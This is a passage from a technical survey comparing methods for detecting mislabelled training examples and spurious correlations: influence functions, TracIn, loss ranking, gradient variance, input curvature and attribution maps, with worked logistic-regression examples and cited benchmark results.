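Another experiment in the same paper compares influence with a simple form of feature attribution, inspecting the model's weights. The researchers trained a logistic regression on hospital data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would be readmitted. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the other 21, so 3 of the remaining 4 children had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight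 than the feature marking a patient as a child. When the researchers calculated influence on one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples. This shows that influence can trace a fault to particular training examples when the weights do not, although the four children's labels were correct, so the experiment was not an example of label cleaning.

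Pruthi and colleagues trained a deep network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the training labels to the wrong class to which an earlier model had given the highest probability. The new network fitted 99.6% of the training labels, so it must have memorised at least 96% of the wrong ones. TracIn, calculated for the last layer, still placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and a method called representer points each placed fewer than half of them there.

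About 40% of the labels in the first fifth of TracIn's list were therefore wrong, compared with 10% in a random order. The researchers also found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. The main comparison did not include a ranking by loss. Ranking by the final loss would probably have worked badly because the network had memorised so many wrong labels, but ranking by the average loss over the same checkpoints might have worked much better.

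Jia and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels of Fashion MNIST and ranked the examples by their value, lowest first. The nearest-neighbour version of Shapley values, using features from a network trained on ImageNet, found the errors fastest. All the Shapley methods did better than leaving out one example at a time. The comparison in the main text did not include the loss either.

### Comparing influence with the loss on other models

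The most extensive comparison of influence methods with the loss uses boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees and often work better than neural networks on tabular data. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, used 22 datasets and four common software packages. They corrupted 40% of the training labels, ranked the examples with each method, and counted how many errors a person would find by inspecting between 5% and 30% of the data.

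The best two methods were BoostIn, an influence method that adapts TracIn to trees, and a simplified influence function. They ranked slightly above the loss on average, but all three found similar numbers of errors.

The influence methods achieved this small lead with extra information. In the main comparison, they measured each training example's influence on a set of test examples whose labels the researchers had not corrupted, while the loss can be used without such a set. It is unclear whether the lead would remain without one, because the summary results don't include a figure for self-influence. The noise level was also high, and eight of the datasets were regression problems, where a "wrong label" is a random number instead of a wrong class.

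Influence did better than the loss in both the Enron and boosted-tree studies, but its advantage was much less decisive in the boosted-tree paper by Brophy and colleagues, which covers far more datasets. Neither study tested deep networks, where the difference between final loss and influence over the course of training should matter most.

### Recent evidence

Myrtakis and colleagues used TracIn to compare four ways of scoring each training example by its influence. One was self-influence, and the other three combined the example's influence on many validation examples, which the researchers assumed were correctly labelled. They used three image and three tabular datasets, and they report that self-influence detects uniform noise effectively when more than 10% of the labels are wrong. Many real datasets have fewer errors. The researchers also set the threshold for flagging labels from the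 known share of errors, which a developer cleaning real data would have to estimate.

The formula for self-influence gives a reason to expect worse results when the noise is confined to one class. If many dogs are labelled "bird" and no other class is affected, deleting one of them changes little because the model still learns the wrong label from the others. Deleting one of two copies has a similarly small effect.

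A similar effect may explain their finding that none of the four scores could detect anomalies, such as a group of clothing images added to a set of handwritten digits. The clothing images differ from the digits but resemble one another, so the network can learn them as a group. An input therefore has high leverage only if it is rare, not merely different from most of the data.

The study did not test the loss as a score, so it shows which influence score works best but not whether influence is worth calculating.

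To interpret an influence score, we also need to know which model behaviour the researchers measured. In logistic regression, an example's influence on the log-odds of its own recorded label is |p − y| xᵀH⁻¹x, where the residual is not squared. With this measure, the unusual but correctly labelled input (2, 3) scores 17.5 and the mislabelled input (1, 1) scores 7.3, which reverses their order.

### Are the estimates accurate enough?

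Influence functions assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks satisfy neither assumption. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) showed in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence estimates often fail to predict what happens when someone deletes an example and retrains the network.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed the mismatch but argued that retraining is the wrong standard. Most of it has three causes:

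- A network retrained from a random start can end at a different minimum, whichever example is missing.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. This keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Developers usually stop training early, so further training changes the network even if they delete nothing.

The researchers then defined a quantity that takes these conditions into account. It starts from the trained network and measures the effect of removing an example while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to what they were. On MNIST, the correlation between the estimated change in test loss and the change after retraining from scratch was −0.55 for a small fully connected network and 0.09 for a ResNet-20. The correlation between the estimates and the new quantity was 0.98 and 0.81, respectively.

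Koh and Liang had earlier found a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the results of retraining for a convolutional network, but they continued training from the existing parameters and checked only the 100 most influential examples, whereas Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random. Small effects are harder to distinguish from the other consequences of retraining.

For label cleaning, the order of the scores matters more than their accuracy. In the example with the memorised label, a self-influence of 184 predicts that deleting that example from a training set of 1,000 would raise its loss by 0.18. If the other two weights stay fixed, the true increase is 1.06, because the third weight returns to zero and the loss rises from 0.25 to 1.31. With the correct label, the formula predicts 0.06 and the true increase is 0.20. Both estimates are much too low, but they rank the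 two cases correctly.

Bae and colleagues also tested detection by giving random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST and training a small network. A person who inspected the top 20% of the data, ranked by their new quantity, would find more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions gave similar results. They compared these rankings only with a random order, not with a ranking by loss. The result counters the claim that the estimates are too fragile to be useful, but only for an easy dataset. When Pruthi and colleagues applied influence functions to the last layer on CIFAR-10, inspecting 20% of the data found fewer than half of the wrong labels.

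Influence can also fade during training. Once the network has fitted a wrong label, the residual is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if the example had a strong effect earlier. Myrtakis and colleagues cite this as one reason for choosing TracIn over methods that use only the final model. Using several checkpoints helps only if some come from before the network memorised the label, so it isn't an option for a developer who has only the finished model. Pruthi and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than evenly spaced ones.

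### Cost

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid calculating it directly. They use repeated products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. To find the influence of every training example on one test image, they need to solve for H⁻¹∇ℓ only once, for the test image. Self-influence requires a separate solution for every training example. This is a practical reason to use TracIn, which needs one gradient per example at each checkpoint.

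Brophy and colleagues compared the running times of influence methods for boosted trees. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, they calculated the influence of all the training examples on one test email. BoostIn took about half a second. The full adaptation of influence functions, which is meant to avoid retraining, took an hour and 45 minutes, while retraining without each example in turn took 51 minutes.

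In 2020, Feldman and Zhang introduced another method, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compares the models trained on it with those that weren't. Brophy and colleagues trained 4,000 models this way, each on 70% of the data. The number of models does not have to grow with the dataset, but training them still takes far more computation than recording the loss during one training run.

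### What a trusted set adds

Self-influence doesn't require a set of examples with trusted labels, but Shapley values and other scores based on validation performance do. Checking the labels for such a set takes time, but the set can help distinguish mislabelled examples from rare, correctly labelled ones.

In logistic regression, the influence of one example on another is

(p − y)(p′ − y′) xᵀH⁻¹x′

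Suppose someone has confirmed that an example with input (1, 1) has label 1. The unusual training example, with input (2, 3) and label 1, has an influence of 1.81 on this trusted example, so deleting it would raise the trusted example's loss. A training example with input (1, 1) and the wrong label 0 has an influence of −1.97, so deleting it would lower that loss. The two training examples were hard to tell apart by their self-influence scores, 4.70 and 5.34, but their influences on the trusted example have opposite signs.

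This works only if the trusted set includes examples similar to the one being checked. A trusted set without any dogs of an uncommon breed offers little evidence about the label of such a dog. Combining the scores can also hide an example's strong effects. Myrtakis and colleagues point out that positive and negative influences on different validation examples can cancel out, leaving a total near zero. Averaging absolute values prevents this, but the result no longer shows whether the example helps or harms.

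### Showing an annotator the contradiction

A high influence score tells an annotator that a label is suspicious but not why. Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, developed a method called CINCER that answers this with a second training example. It is designed for data that arrive one example at a time:

1. An annotator labels a new example, and the model compares this label with its own prediction.
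2. If the model considers another class much more probable, CINCER treats the example as suspicious.
3. It searches the existing training data for a counter-example, an influential example whose label conflicts most strongly with the new one according to the model.
4. The annotator sees both examples and can correct either label, both or neither.

CINCER finds the counter-example using a version of influence functions that replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. Bae and colleagues explain that, for common losses, this matrix equals an approximation of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues, which makes it easier to invert reliably.

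The logistic regression formula shows how such a search works. Suppose the suspicious example is (1, 1) with label 0. Another training example at (1, 1) with label 1 has an influence of −1.97 on it, and the example at (2, 3) with label 1 has an influence of −4.92. An example at (1, −1) has zero influence, whatever its label, because the dot product of the two inputs is zero. A search that used only influence would choose (2, 3), because that example raises the loss on the suspicious label the most.

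The annotator checking the photograph of a dog labelled "bird" might see a similar photograph labelled "dog" next to it, and could then see the conflict without knowing anything about the model. An attribution map of the first photograph could not show this conflict, because the evidence against the label is in another training example.

The annotator may also find that the new label is right and the old one is wrong. Methods that check only incoming examples never correct errors already in the training set, and those errors may then lead the model to flag correct labels as suspicious. Teso and colleagues report that cleaning the counter-examples as well led to substantially better data and models. If both labels are correct, the annotator leaves them alone but learns that the model has trouble telling the two examples apart.

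## Scores computed from attributions

An attribution method produces a map for each example but doesn't rank the maps for review. Pickler and colleagues define a wrong-label detector as a function that assigns one noise score to each example and its recorded label. A developer can sort examples by this score or compare it with a threshold. An attribution map of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 50,176 scores, and the method doesn't specify what in those scores would suggest a wrong label.

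Idahl, Lyu and colleagues describe this selection problem in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. They removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, and a model trained on the rest learned to treat the word as a sign of praise. Its accuracy on test sentences with "movie" fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. The attribution maps made the fault easy to notice, but only in sentences containing the word, which made up less than 3.3% of the data. A person who looked at 100 randomly chosen maps would see about three for such sentences. The researchers object that many evaluations avoid this problem by showing people only the examples affected by a fault.

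Submodular Pick and spectral relevance clustering are two ways to choose which attribution maps to inspect. Submodular Pick, which was introduced with LIME, selects a small set of examples that together cover the features that matter most across the dataset. Spectral relevance clustering groups similar maps. Both methods find patterns that many examples share, so neither is likely to pick out an isolated label error.

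### Reducing a map to one number

Attribution maps don't come in a ranked order, but a score computed from each map could be used to rank the training examples. If the score ranked mislabelled examples above correctly labelled ones, attributions would carry a usable signal about labels. The score would be worth computing only if it also did this better than the training loss, which takes less compute.

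In logistic regression, neither the logit gradient nor the length of the loss gradient gives a score that finds mislabelled examples better than the loss does. As shown earlier, the logit gradient is w for every example, so any score computed from it alone is also the same for every example. The loss gradient, (p − y)w, has length |p − y|‖w‖, and ranking examples by this length gives the same order as ranking them by loss.

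SHAP values have a similar limitation. They add up to the explained quantity minus its average over a set of reference inputs. If they explain the loss, that average depends only on the recorded class, so within each class the sum ranks examples exactly as the loss does. A detector built on SHAP values can improve on that ranking only by using how the values are distributed over the features. In deep networks, gradients also differ between examples, so a score could contain information that the loss lacks.

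### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, measure how much an example's gradient map changes during training. They save K checkpoints and compute the gradient S of one logit with respect to each pixel i at each checkpoint t. With μ_i for the pixel's average gradient, the score is

VoG_i = √(1/K) Σ_t (S_{t,i} − μ_i)²

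An ordinary variance divides by K rather than √K, but this constant factor doesn't affect the ranking. An example's score is the average of VoG_i over all pixels, adjusted using the mean and standard deviation for its class.

The label can select the logit used in this score, since the researchers allow either the recorded class or the predicted one, and it also affects the parameters at every checkpoint. The formula does not include the loss. In logistic regression, the gradient at checkpoint t is w_t for every example, so all examples would get the same score before the class adjustment. Any signal must come from a deep network's response changing differently for different images.

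The researchers tested for such a signal by shuffling 20% of the training labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and training a ResNet-18 until it fitted every label. On CIFAR-10, the 10,000 examples with shuffled labels had an average score of 0.85, against 0.62 for the other 40,000. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.82 and 0.54. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

With 50,000 examples, however, even a small difference is statistically significant. The standard deviations on CIFAR-10 were 0.75 and 0.54, so the two groups overlap heavily. If the scores were normally distributed, these figures would imply an AUROC of about 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on CIFAR-100. The scores are probably skewed, so this is a rough estimate. About a tenth of the shuffled CIFAR-10 labels would also have stayed correct by chance, which makes the measured difference slightly smaller. Even so,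 an annotator who followed this ranking would do only a little better than one working in random order.

Agarwal and colleagues do not report an AUROC for the examples with shuffled labels or compare the score with the loss on those examples. Their AUROC of 0.85 is for a different task, recognising corrupted images of digits.

Whether a high score indicates a likely error also depends on the checkpoints used to compute it. Test images with high scores were misclassified most often when the checkpoints came from the last three epochs, but had low error rates when they came from the first three. A developer who chose the wrong checkpoints might therefore start inspecting the list at the end where errors are rarer.

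### Curvature of the loss

The best results for a score computed from input gradients come from *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024). Their score measures how much the gradient of the loss changes when the pixels change slightly. If a network has memorised one photograph of a dog as "bird" but still recognises similar photographs as dogs, its output must change quickly near that photograph.

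The exact measure uses H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input (not the parameters, as for influence functions). The sum of the squared eigenvalues of H is large if the loss curves strongly in any direction. To avoid computing H, the researchers add or subtract a small amount h at every pixel, with random signs given by a vector v, and see how much the gradient changes:

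Curv(x) = (1/nT) Σ_t Σ_i ‖∇ₓℓ_t(x + hv_i) − ∇ₓℓ_t(x)‖²

They use n = 10 random vectors and average over all T training epochs.

The loss depends on the recorded label, but its curvature may not. The cross-entropy loss is −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k), and the label appears only in the first term. If the logits are linear functions of the input, the second derivative of that term is zero. For logistic regression,

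H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ

and the sum of squared eigenvalues is p²(1 − p)²‖w‖⁴. With the weights (2, −1) and p = 0.731 from the earlier example, this is 0.97 whether the label is 0 or 1.

A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, so the same argument applies inside each region. The label can still affect the score directly when the step from x to x + hv switches some units on or off. Otherwise it affects the score only through the training history, because a network has to change its prediction to memorise a wrong label. The two dog photographs from the table of training stages show this effect. At the second stage, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for both, so p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both, although their losses are 2.30 and 0.11. The values of p(1 − p) separate at the third stage, when the probability of "bird" for the mislabelled photograph passes through 0.40.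 Averaged over the four stages, p²(1 − p)² is 0.032 for the mislabelled photograph and 0.018 for the other, a ratio of 1.8. Their average losses are 0.98 and 0.21, a ratio of 4.7.

This calculation leaves out the logit gradients, which differ between images in a deep network and may be especially large around a memorised image. Experiments are needed to determine whether these differences make up for the weaker dependence on the label.

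The researchers changed between 1% and 10% of the labels in each class to random wrong ones and trained a ResNet-18. The table gives the AUROC of curvature and four other scores at 1% and 10%.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 1% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-100, 1% wrong | CIFAR-100, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.974 | 0.929 | 0.909 | 0.843 |
| Inconfidence | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.850 | 0.834 |
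| Confident learning | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Second-split forgetting | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.948 | 0.910 |
| Curvature with second-split forgetting | 0.975 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.919 |

Second-split forgetting measures how quickly a network forgets an example once training continues without it. It did better than curvature on CIFAR-100 at every noise rate, but worse on CIFAR-10. Combining the two worked best on both datasets. On MNIST, curvature scored at least 0.999 throughout.

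These figures show that input gradients contain some information about wrong labels, but an annotator may still have to check many correctly labelled images to find the mislabelled ones. At a noise rate of 1%, CIFAR-10 has 500 wrong labels and 49,500 right ones, so an AUROC of 0.974 means that, on average, about 1,290 correctly labelled images rank above a mislabelled one. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy argue in the 2023 version of their paper that AUROC is more reliable than precision and recall when wrong labels are rare. But precision and recall are more reliable for an annotator with a fixed budget, as the earlier comparison of rankings A and B showed.

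In the same version, the researchers "do not claim that curvature is the best way of finding mislabeled examples". They recommend using it along with other checks, mainly because it finds faults that other scores miss. When they trained without a penalty on large weights, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels, such as "girl" and "baby". In ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 were too. The formula for logistic regression suggests that this happens because a network can't satisfy two labels for identical images, so p stays near 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. Comparing the images directly would also find exact copies, without any training.

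Curvature also produces false alarms. In Fashion MNIST, dark clothes with low contrast tended to get high scores, although their labels weren't necessarily wrong.

### Comparing curvature with the loss

In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, inconfidence is the closest baseline to the loss, and curvature beat it at every noise rate on all three datasets. In the 2023 version, they define inconfidence as one minus the confidence, without specifying the class. If they mean the probability of the recorded class, inconfidence ranks examples in the same order as the loss at that point in training. They also don't say whether they averaged inconfidence over the epochs, as they did with curvature.

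Averaging curvature over epochs makes a large difference. On CIFAR-100, the average training-set curvature rose until about epoch 20 and then fell, because a network that is very confident in its predictions hardly responds to small changes in the pixels. An older version of the measure, which used only the end of training and a single direction, had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with memorisation scores from thousands of trained models, compared with 0.82 for the new measure. A fair baseline would therefore be the loss averaged over the same epochs, but the paper does not include one.

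Two of the three researchers later studied that baseline in *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025), which adds up each example's loss over the whole of training to get its cumulative sample loss. The paper reports state-of-the-art detection of mislabelled examples with about one-fourteenth of the computation that curvature requires. The extra computation is even smaller, because ordinary training already computes the losses. If the result holds generally, there is little reason to compute curvature just to find wrong labels.

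Their theory helps to explain why the loss and the input gradients give similar information. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. The gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀg, and the gradient with respect to the weights is gxᵀ. It follows that

‖∇ₓℓ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖∇_W ℓ‖ / ‖x‖

An example that has little effect on the first layer's weights must also have a small input gradient. TracIn's self-influence sums squared gradients with respect to the weights, so a score that sums squared input gradients of the loss is closely related to it.

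Ravikumar and colleagues define an example's learning time as the point in training when its average squared input gradient falls below a threshold. They prove that, under standard assumptions about training, cumulative loss sets an upper limit on average learning time, which in turn sets an upper limit on average memorisation. A group of examples with low cumulative loss therefore can't be heavily memorised on average, but a single example with high cumulative loss may be hard to learn for reasons unrelated to its label. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) develops a similar theory for curvature.

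Input gradients are still an option where speed matters. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* introduces a score called CSG and reports state-of-the-art detection of mislabelled examples. It also reports that CSG is about 140 times faster than curvature and 10 times faster than cumulative loss. This speed depends partly on stopping early, when the size of the network's weights peaks. Ravikumar and colleagues use "sample gradient" to mean the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If CSG uses the term in the same way, it depends directly on the recorded label through the residual, unlike an attribution map of a logit.

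### Detectors for a finished network

Cumulative loss and average curvature need measurements from training. Some recent detectors instead examine the trained network's internals, but they do not attribute its output to pixels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* takes the activations of an intermediate layer, reduces them to fewer dimensions, fits a Gaussian model and flags outliers. The rationale is that the network loses much information between this layer and the output. The layer may still separate dogs from birds after the network has learned to predict the wrong label.

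Li and colleagues compute a few numbers for each example, called its allocation, and flag the example if its allocation fits the nearest other class better than the recorded one. On networks that had already fitted the wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the share of examples flagged was 54% to 96% of the true noise rate. Noise estimates based on predictions or on margins between features fell to between 0% and 6% of the true rate. These figures don't show how many of the flagged examples were mislabelled. However, removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy by up to 47 points, while removing the same number of random examples did not raise it.

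This rule tests the recorded label against an alternative, which an attribution map for a single logit does not do. Its success on fitted networks shows that a network can have low loss on a wrong label and still retain some information about the error.

### Maps of an image and its mirror image

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learn From All*, found another trace of memorised labels in photographs of faces. One face in their data showed surprise but had the label "sad". A network had memorised the label by focusing on the frown and ignoring the open mouth. When the researchers mirrored the photograph, the network predicted "surprise". A mirrored face has the same expression, so the different predictions suggest that the network memorised the label of that one image.

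Their method, Erasing Attention Consistency, penalises such disagreement during training. For each class j, the attention map at position (h, w) is

M_j(h, w) = Σ_c W(j, c) F_c(h, w)

where F_c is the output of channel c in the last convolutional layer and W(j, c) is the weight connecting that channel to class j. The method computes these maps for the image and its mirror image, flips the second set back, and adds the average distance between the two sets to the training loss. If a map has the values (3, 1, 0) from left to right and the mirror image gives (0, 1, 3), the distance is zero. If the mirror image gives (1, 2, 1), the distance is √6, or about 2.4.

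This distance covers the maps of every class, so it doesn't directly use the recorded label. The label affects training only through the ordinary classification loss, which the researchers compute for the original image but not for its mirror image. They also erase random patches so that the network can't simply memorise both versions.

With 30% of the labels wrong in RAF-DB's 12,271 training photographs of faces, the method raised test accuracy from 75.5% to 84.4%. Without random erasing, the method reached only 76.3%. With 10% of the labels wrong, the full method raised accuracy from 81.0% to 88.0%. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

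These results show that consistent maps make training more robust. They do not show that inconsistent maps identify wrong labels, because the researchers did not rank examples by the distance between their maps or compare such a ranking with the loss. Their plots suggest that the loss is better for finding wrong labels. After 60 epochs of ordinary training with wrong labels, nearly all the losses were close to zero, but with the new method, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled photographs stayed clearly separate. A developer could therefore use the maps during training and then find the errors by loss.

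A developer could also check for disagreement without maps by comparing the network's predictions for the image and its mirror image. Either check would probably fail on a network trained with mirrored copies of every image, a common technique, because the network could memorise the wrong label for both versions. Neither check makes sense for data whose meaning changes when mirrored, such as text.

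### Expert annotations of features

In model guiding, the method from his doctoral thesis, Adebayo asks an expert which features should matter and changes the model so that its attributions match, rather than asking a person to find something odd in the model's maps. The expert annotates an audit set of 25 to 150 examples with the correct label, the values of features that the expert understands, and the importance of each feature, as −1, 0 or 1. The expert also gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

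Because pixels are hard to annotate in this way, the method first converts the network into one that predicts the expert's features and then combines them linearly. It then looks for new parameters and for a change δ_i to each training label that together minimise the sum of four terms:

- the average size of the label changes, multiplied by a constant γ
- the average loss on the training set with the changed labels
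- the average loss on the audit set, weighted by the expert's confidence
- the mismatch between the model's feature importance and the expert's.

The parameters must also be the ones that training on the changed labels would produce. The expert inspects the examples whose labels change most.

When the parameters are fixed, the method compares the training loss under the recorded label with the loss under another label. Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.10 for the dog photograph labelled "bird". Changing the label to "dog" lowers the photograph's loss from 2.30 to 0.11, so the change is worthwhile if γ is less than about 2.2. The audit set helps by moving the parameters towards ones that an expert would accept.

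Adebayo switched 20% of the training labels in three image datasets, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each, and compared model guiding against influence functions and DUTI. DUTI is an earlier method that also changes training labels to agree with a trusted set, but it uses no feature annotations. The table gives the AUROC for finding the switched labels.

| Method | Water birds and land birds | Bone age from X-rays of hands | Breeds of dog |
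|---|---|---|---|
| DUTI | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Model guiding | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Influence functions | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

DUTI was slightly better at finding wrong labels on every dataset, so the feature annotations had no visible benefit for this task. DUTI was also better at suggesting the correct label on two of the three datasets, most clearly for bone age, where its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the other method. The thesis does not compare either method with ranking by loss, so it is unclear whether even the trusted labels were worth the expert's time.

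The annotations seem to have been more useful for finding examples where the model relied on a shortcut, such as the background of a bird photograph or a tag on an X-ray. On this task, model guiding had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96 on four datasets, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 for a baseline that flags the errors of a simple model. The baseline had no expert annotations, so part of the difference may come from the extra information.

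## Wrong labels that follow a pattern in the input

Suppose annotators sorting photographs of huskies and wolves label every husky in snow as a wolf. These label errors are systematic because the snow predicts them. A model trained on these labels learns that snow means "wolf", so its predictions match the wrong labels and its loss on them is low. An attribution map of one of these photographs can still highlight the snow.

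The logistic regression from earlier shows how much the scores change. Let class 1 be "husky" and class 0 "wolf". The training set has 1,000 photographs, including 50 huskies in snow with the label 0. Each husky has the input (1, 1) for the animal, with the weights held at 2 and −1, and a third input that is 1 if there is snow. For simplicity, no other photograph contains snow. With the same mild penalty as before (λ = 0.0001), the weight of the snow input satisfies

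v = −50p / (nλ) = −500p

where p is the probability of "husky" for a husky in snow. The solution is v ≈ −5.5 and p ≈ 0.011.

If the annotators had instead mislabelled 50 huskies chosen at random, snow would be unrelated to the labels and v would stay near zero. The table compares these two cases with a correctly labelled husky without snow.

| Score | Wrong label, random error | Wrong label, husky in snow | Correct label, no snow |
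|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.31 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Self-influence | 5.34 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Attribution of the "husky" logit | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, −5.5) | (2, −1, 0) |

Loss and self-influence both rank the random errors above the correct labels, but they rank the huskies in snow below the correct labels. The attributions are the same for random errors and correct labels, but every husky in snow has a large negative score for the snow.

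When only one photograph had the third input, its self-influence was 184. With 50 such photographs, deleting one changes almost nothing. Deleting all 50 would raise the loss on each from 0.01 to 1.31, but a developer would have to know which 50 to delete.

Held-out predictions don't help either. If a developer trains on three quarters of the data, about three quarters of the mislabelled huskies remain, and the model learns nearly the same weight for snow. A trusted set can help if it includes a correctly labelled husky in snow. Each of the 50 wrong labels has an influence of about −17 on that example, so deleting any of them would lower the example's loss. In a more realistic dataset, correctly labelled wolves in snow would also have a negative influence on it, so someone would still have to look at the photographs to find the wrong labels.

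Ranking by loss can even flag the wrong examples when the annotators are inconsistent. Suppose they label 30 of the 50 huskies in snow as wolves, and the model can't distinguish these from the other 20. It gives all 50 a probability of about 0.6 for "wolf". The loss is then about 0.51 on the wrong labels and 0.92 on the right ones, so the 20 correctly labelled photographs rank as more suspicious.

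Real datasets also contain wrong labels that follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit, argues that confident learning, the area under the margin and ranking by loss all assume that label errors are rare. Errors in RVL-CDIP are frequent, and the training, validation and test splits are mislabelled in the same way, so a model trained on the dataset assigns high confidence to wrong labels. The paper concludes that establishing the error rate requires human review.

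### Testing maps on features the model must use

Attribution can help with the huskies only if the maps highlight the features the model uses. The 2020 test with skies and bamboo forests couldn't fully establish this. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on those images could also do well from the animals alone, so a correct map didn't have to highlight only the background.

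Their own test forces the network to use a known feature. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph whose new label was positive. With r = 0.5, the species does not help predict the label, so a network that predicts the labels well must be using the artefact. This resembles an extreme version of the husky example, in which half of the labels are wrong and the artefact shows which ones.

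The researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar species, with 1,000 training photographs of each. They used five kinds of artefact: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise and changes in brightness or hue. For the 70% of networks with test accuracy above 95%, they measured what share of the absolute attribution scores fell in the area that the artefact could change. The share should have been close to 100%.

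None of the five attribution methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the artefact's area covered 40% of the image and a random map would score 40%. The maps often highlighted a watermark when it was present but were worse at showing that its absence had led to a negative prediction. In the husky example, a map might therefore highlight snow in a photograph labelled "wolf" but not show that another photograph was classified as "husky" partly because it had no snow.

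People most need help finding less visible artefacts. Visibility had no consistent effect on most methods' scores, but SHAP highlighted watermarks better when they were larger.

Zhou and colleagues also varied r. When more of the original labels survive, the birds themselves become useful and the artefact deserves less credit. Its Shapley value for accuracy is

½[a(M) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(O)]

where a is the accuracy with the given information, M is the artefact and O is the rest of the image. For a network that is always right, a(M) and a(M, O) are 1, a(∅) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r. Dividing by the total gain in accuracy, 0.5, shows that the artefact should get a share of at least 1.5 − r. If 10% of the labels are flipped, r is 0.9 and the artefact should still get at least 60% of the credit. SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for the other artefacts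 did not follow this trend.

The results for text were also poor. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words as it reads them, reached 97% accuracy. Articles were the only words useful for predicting the label, but they received only 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than the 7.9% expected by chance from their share of the text.

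The researchers recommend a "dry run" before using an attribution method on a real model. A developer first trains a model that must use a known feature, then checks whether the maps highlight it. For the husky data, the developer could assign labels at random, add snow to the images in one class, train a model on them and check whether the maps highlight the snow.

### Signals that nobody suspects

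Zhou and colleagues knew where to look in their tests, but a developer who doesn't suspect the snow has a harder task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They added each signal to one class in three datasets: X-rays of hands for estimating bone age, X-rays of knees for grading arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds.

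To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the signal, they counted the network as faulty. If fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class, they counted it as normal. They then used SSIM to make three comparisons:

- Known signal: the faulty network's map of an image with the signal, compared with a mask of the signal. A high value is good.
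- Unknown signal: the two networks' maps of an image without the signal. A high value means that the fault leaves little trace.
- False alarm: the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. A high value means that the normal network also appears to use it.

The table gives the results for bone age.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
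| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown signal, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps matched the tag fairly well but not the blur. The blur result is less certain because another table in the appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure.

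False alarms occurred even with the tag. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag with an SSIM of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the faulty network, so a developer could not have concluded from a highlighted tag that the network relied on it.

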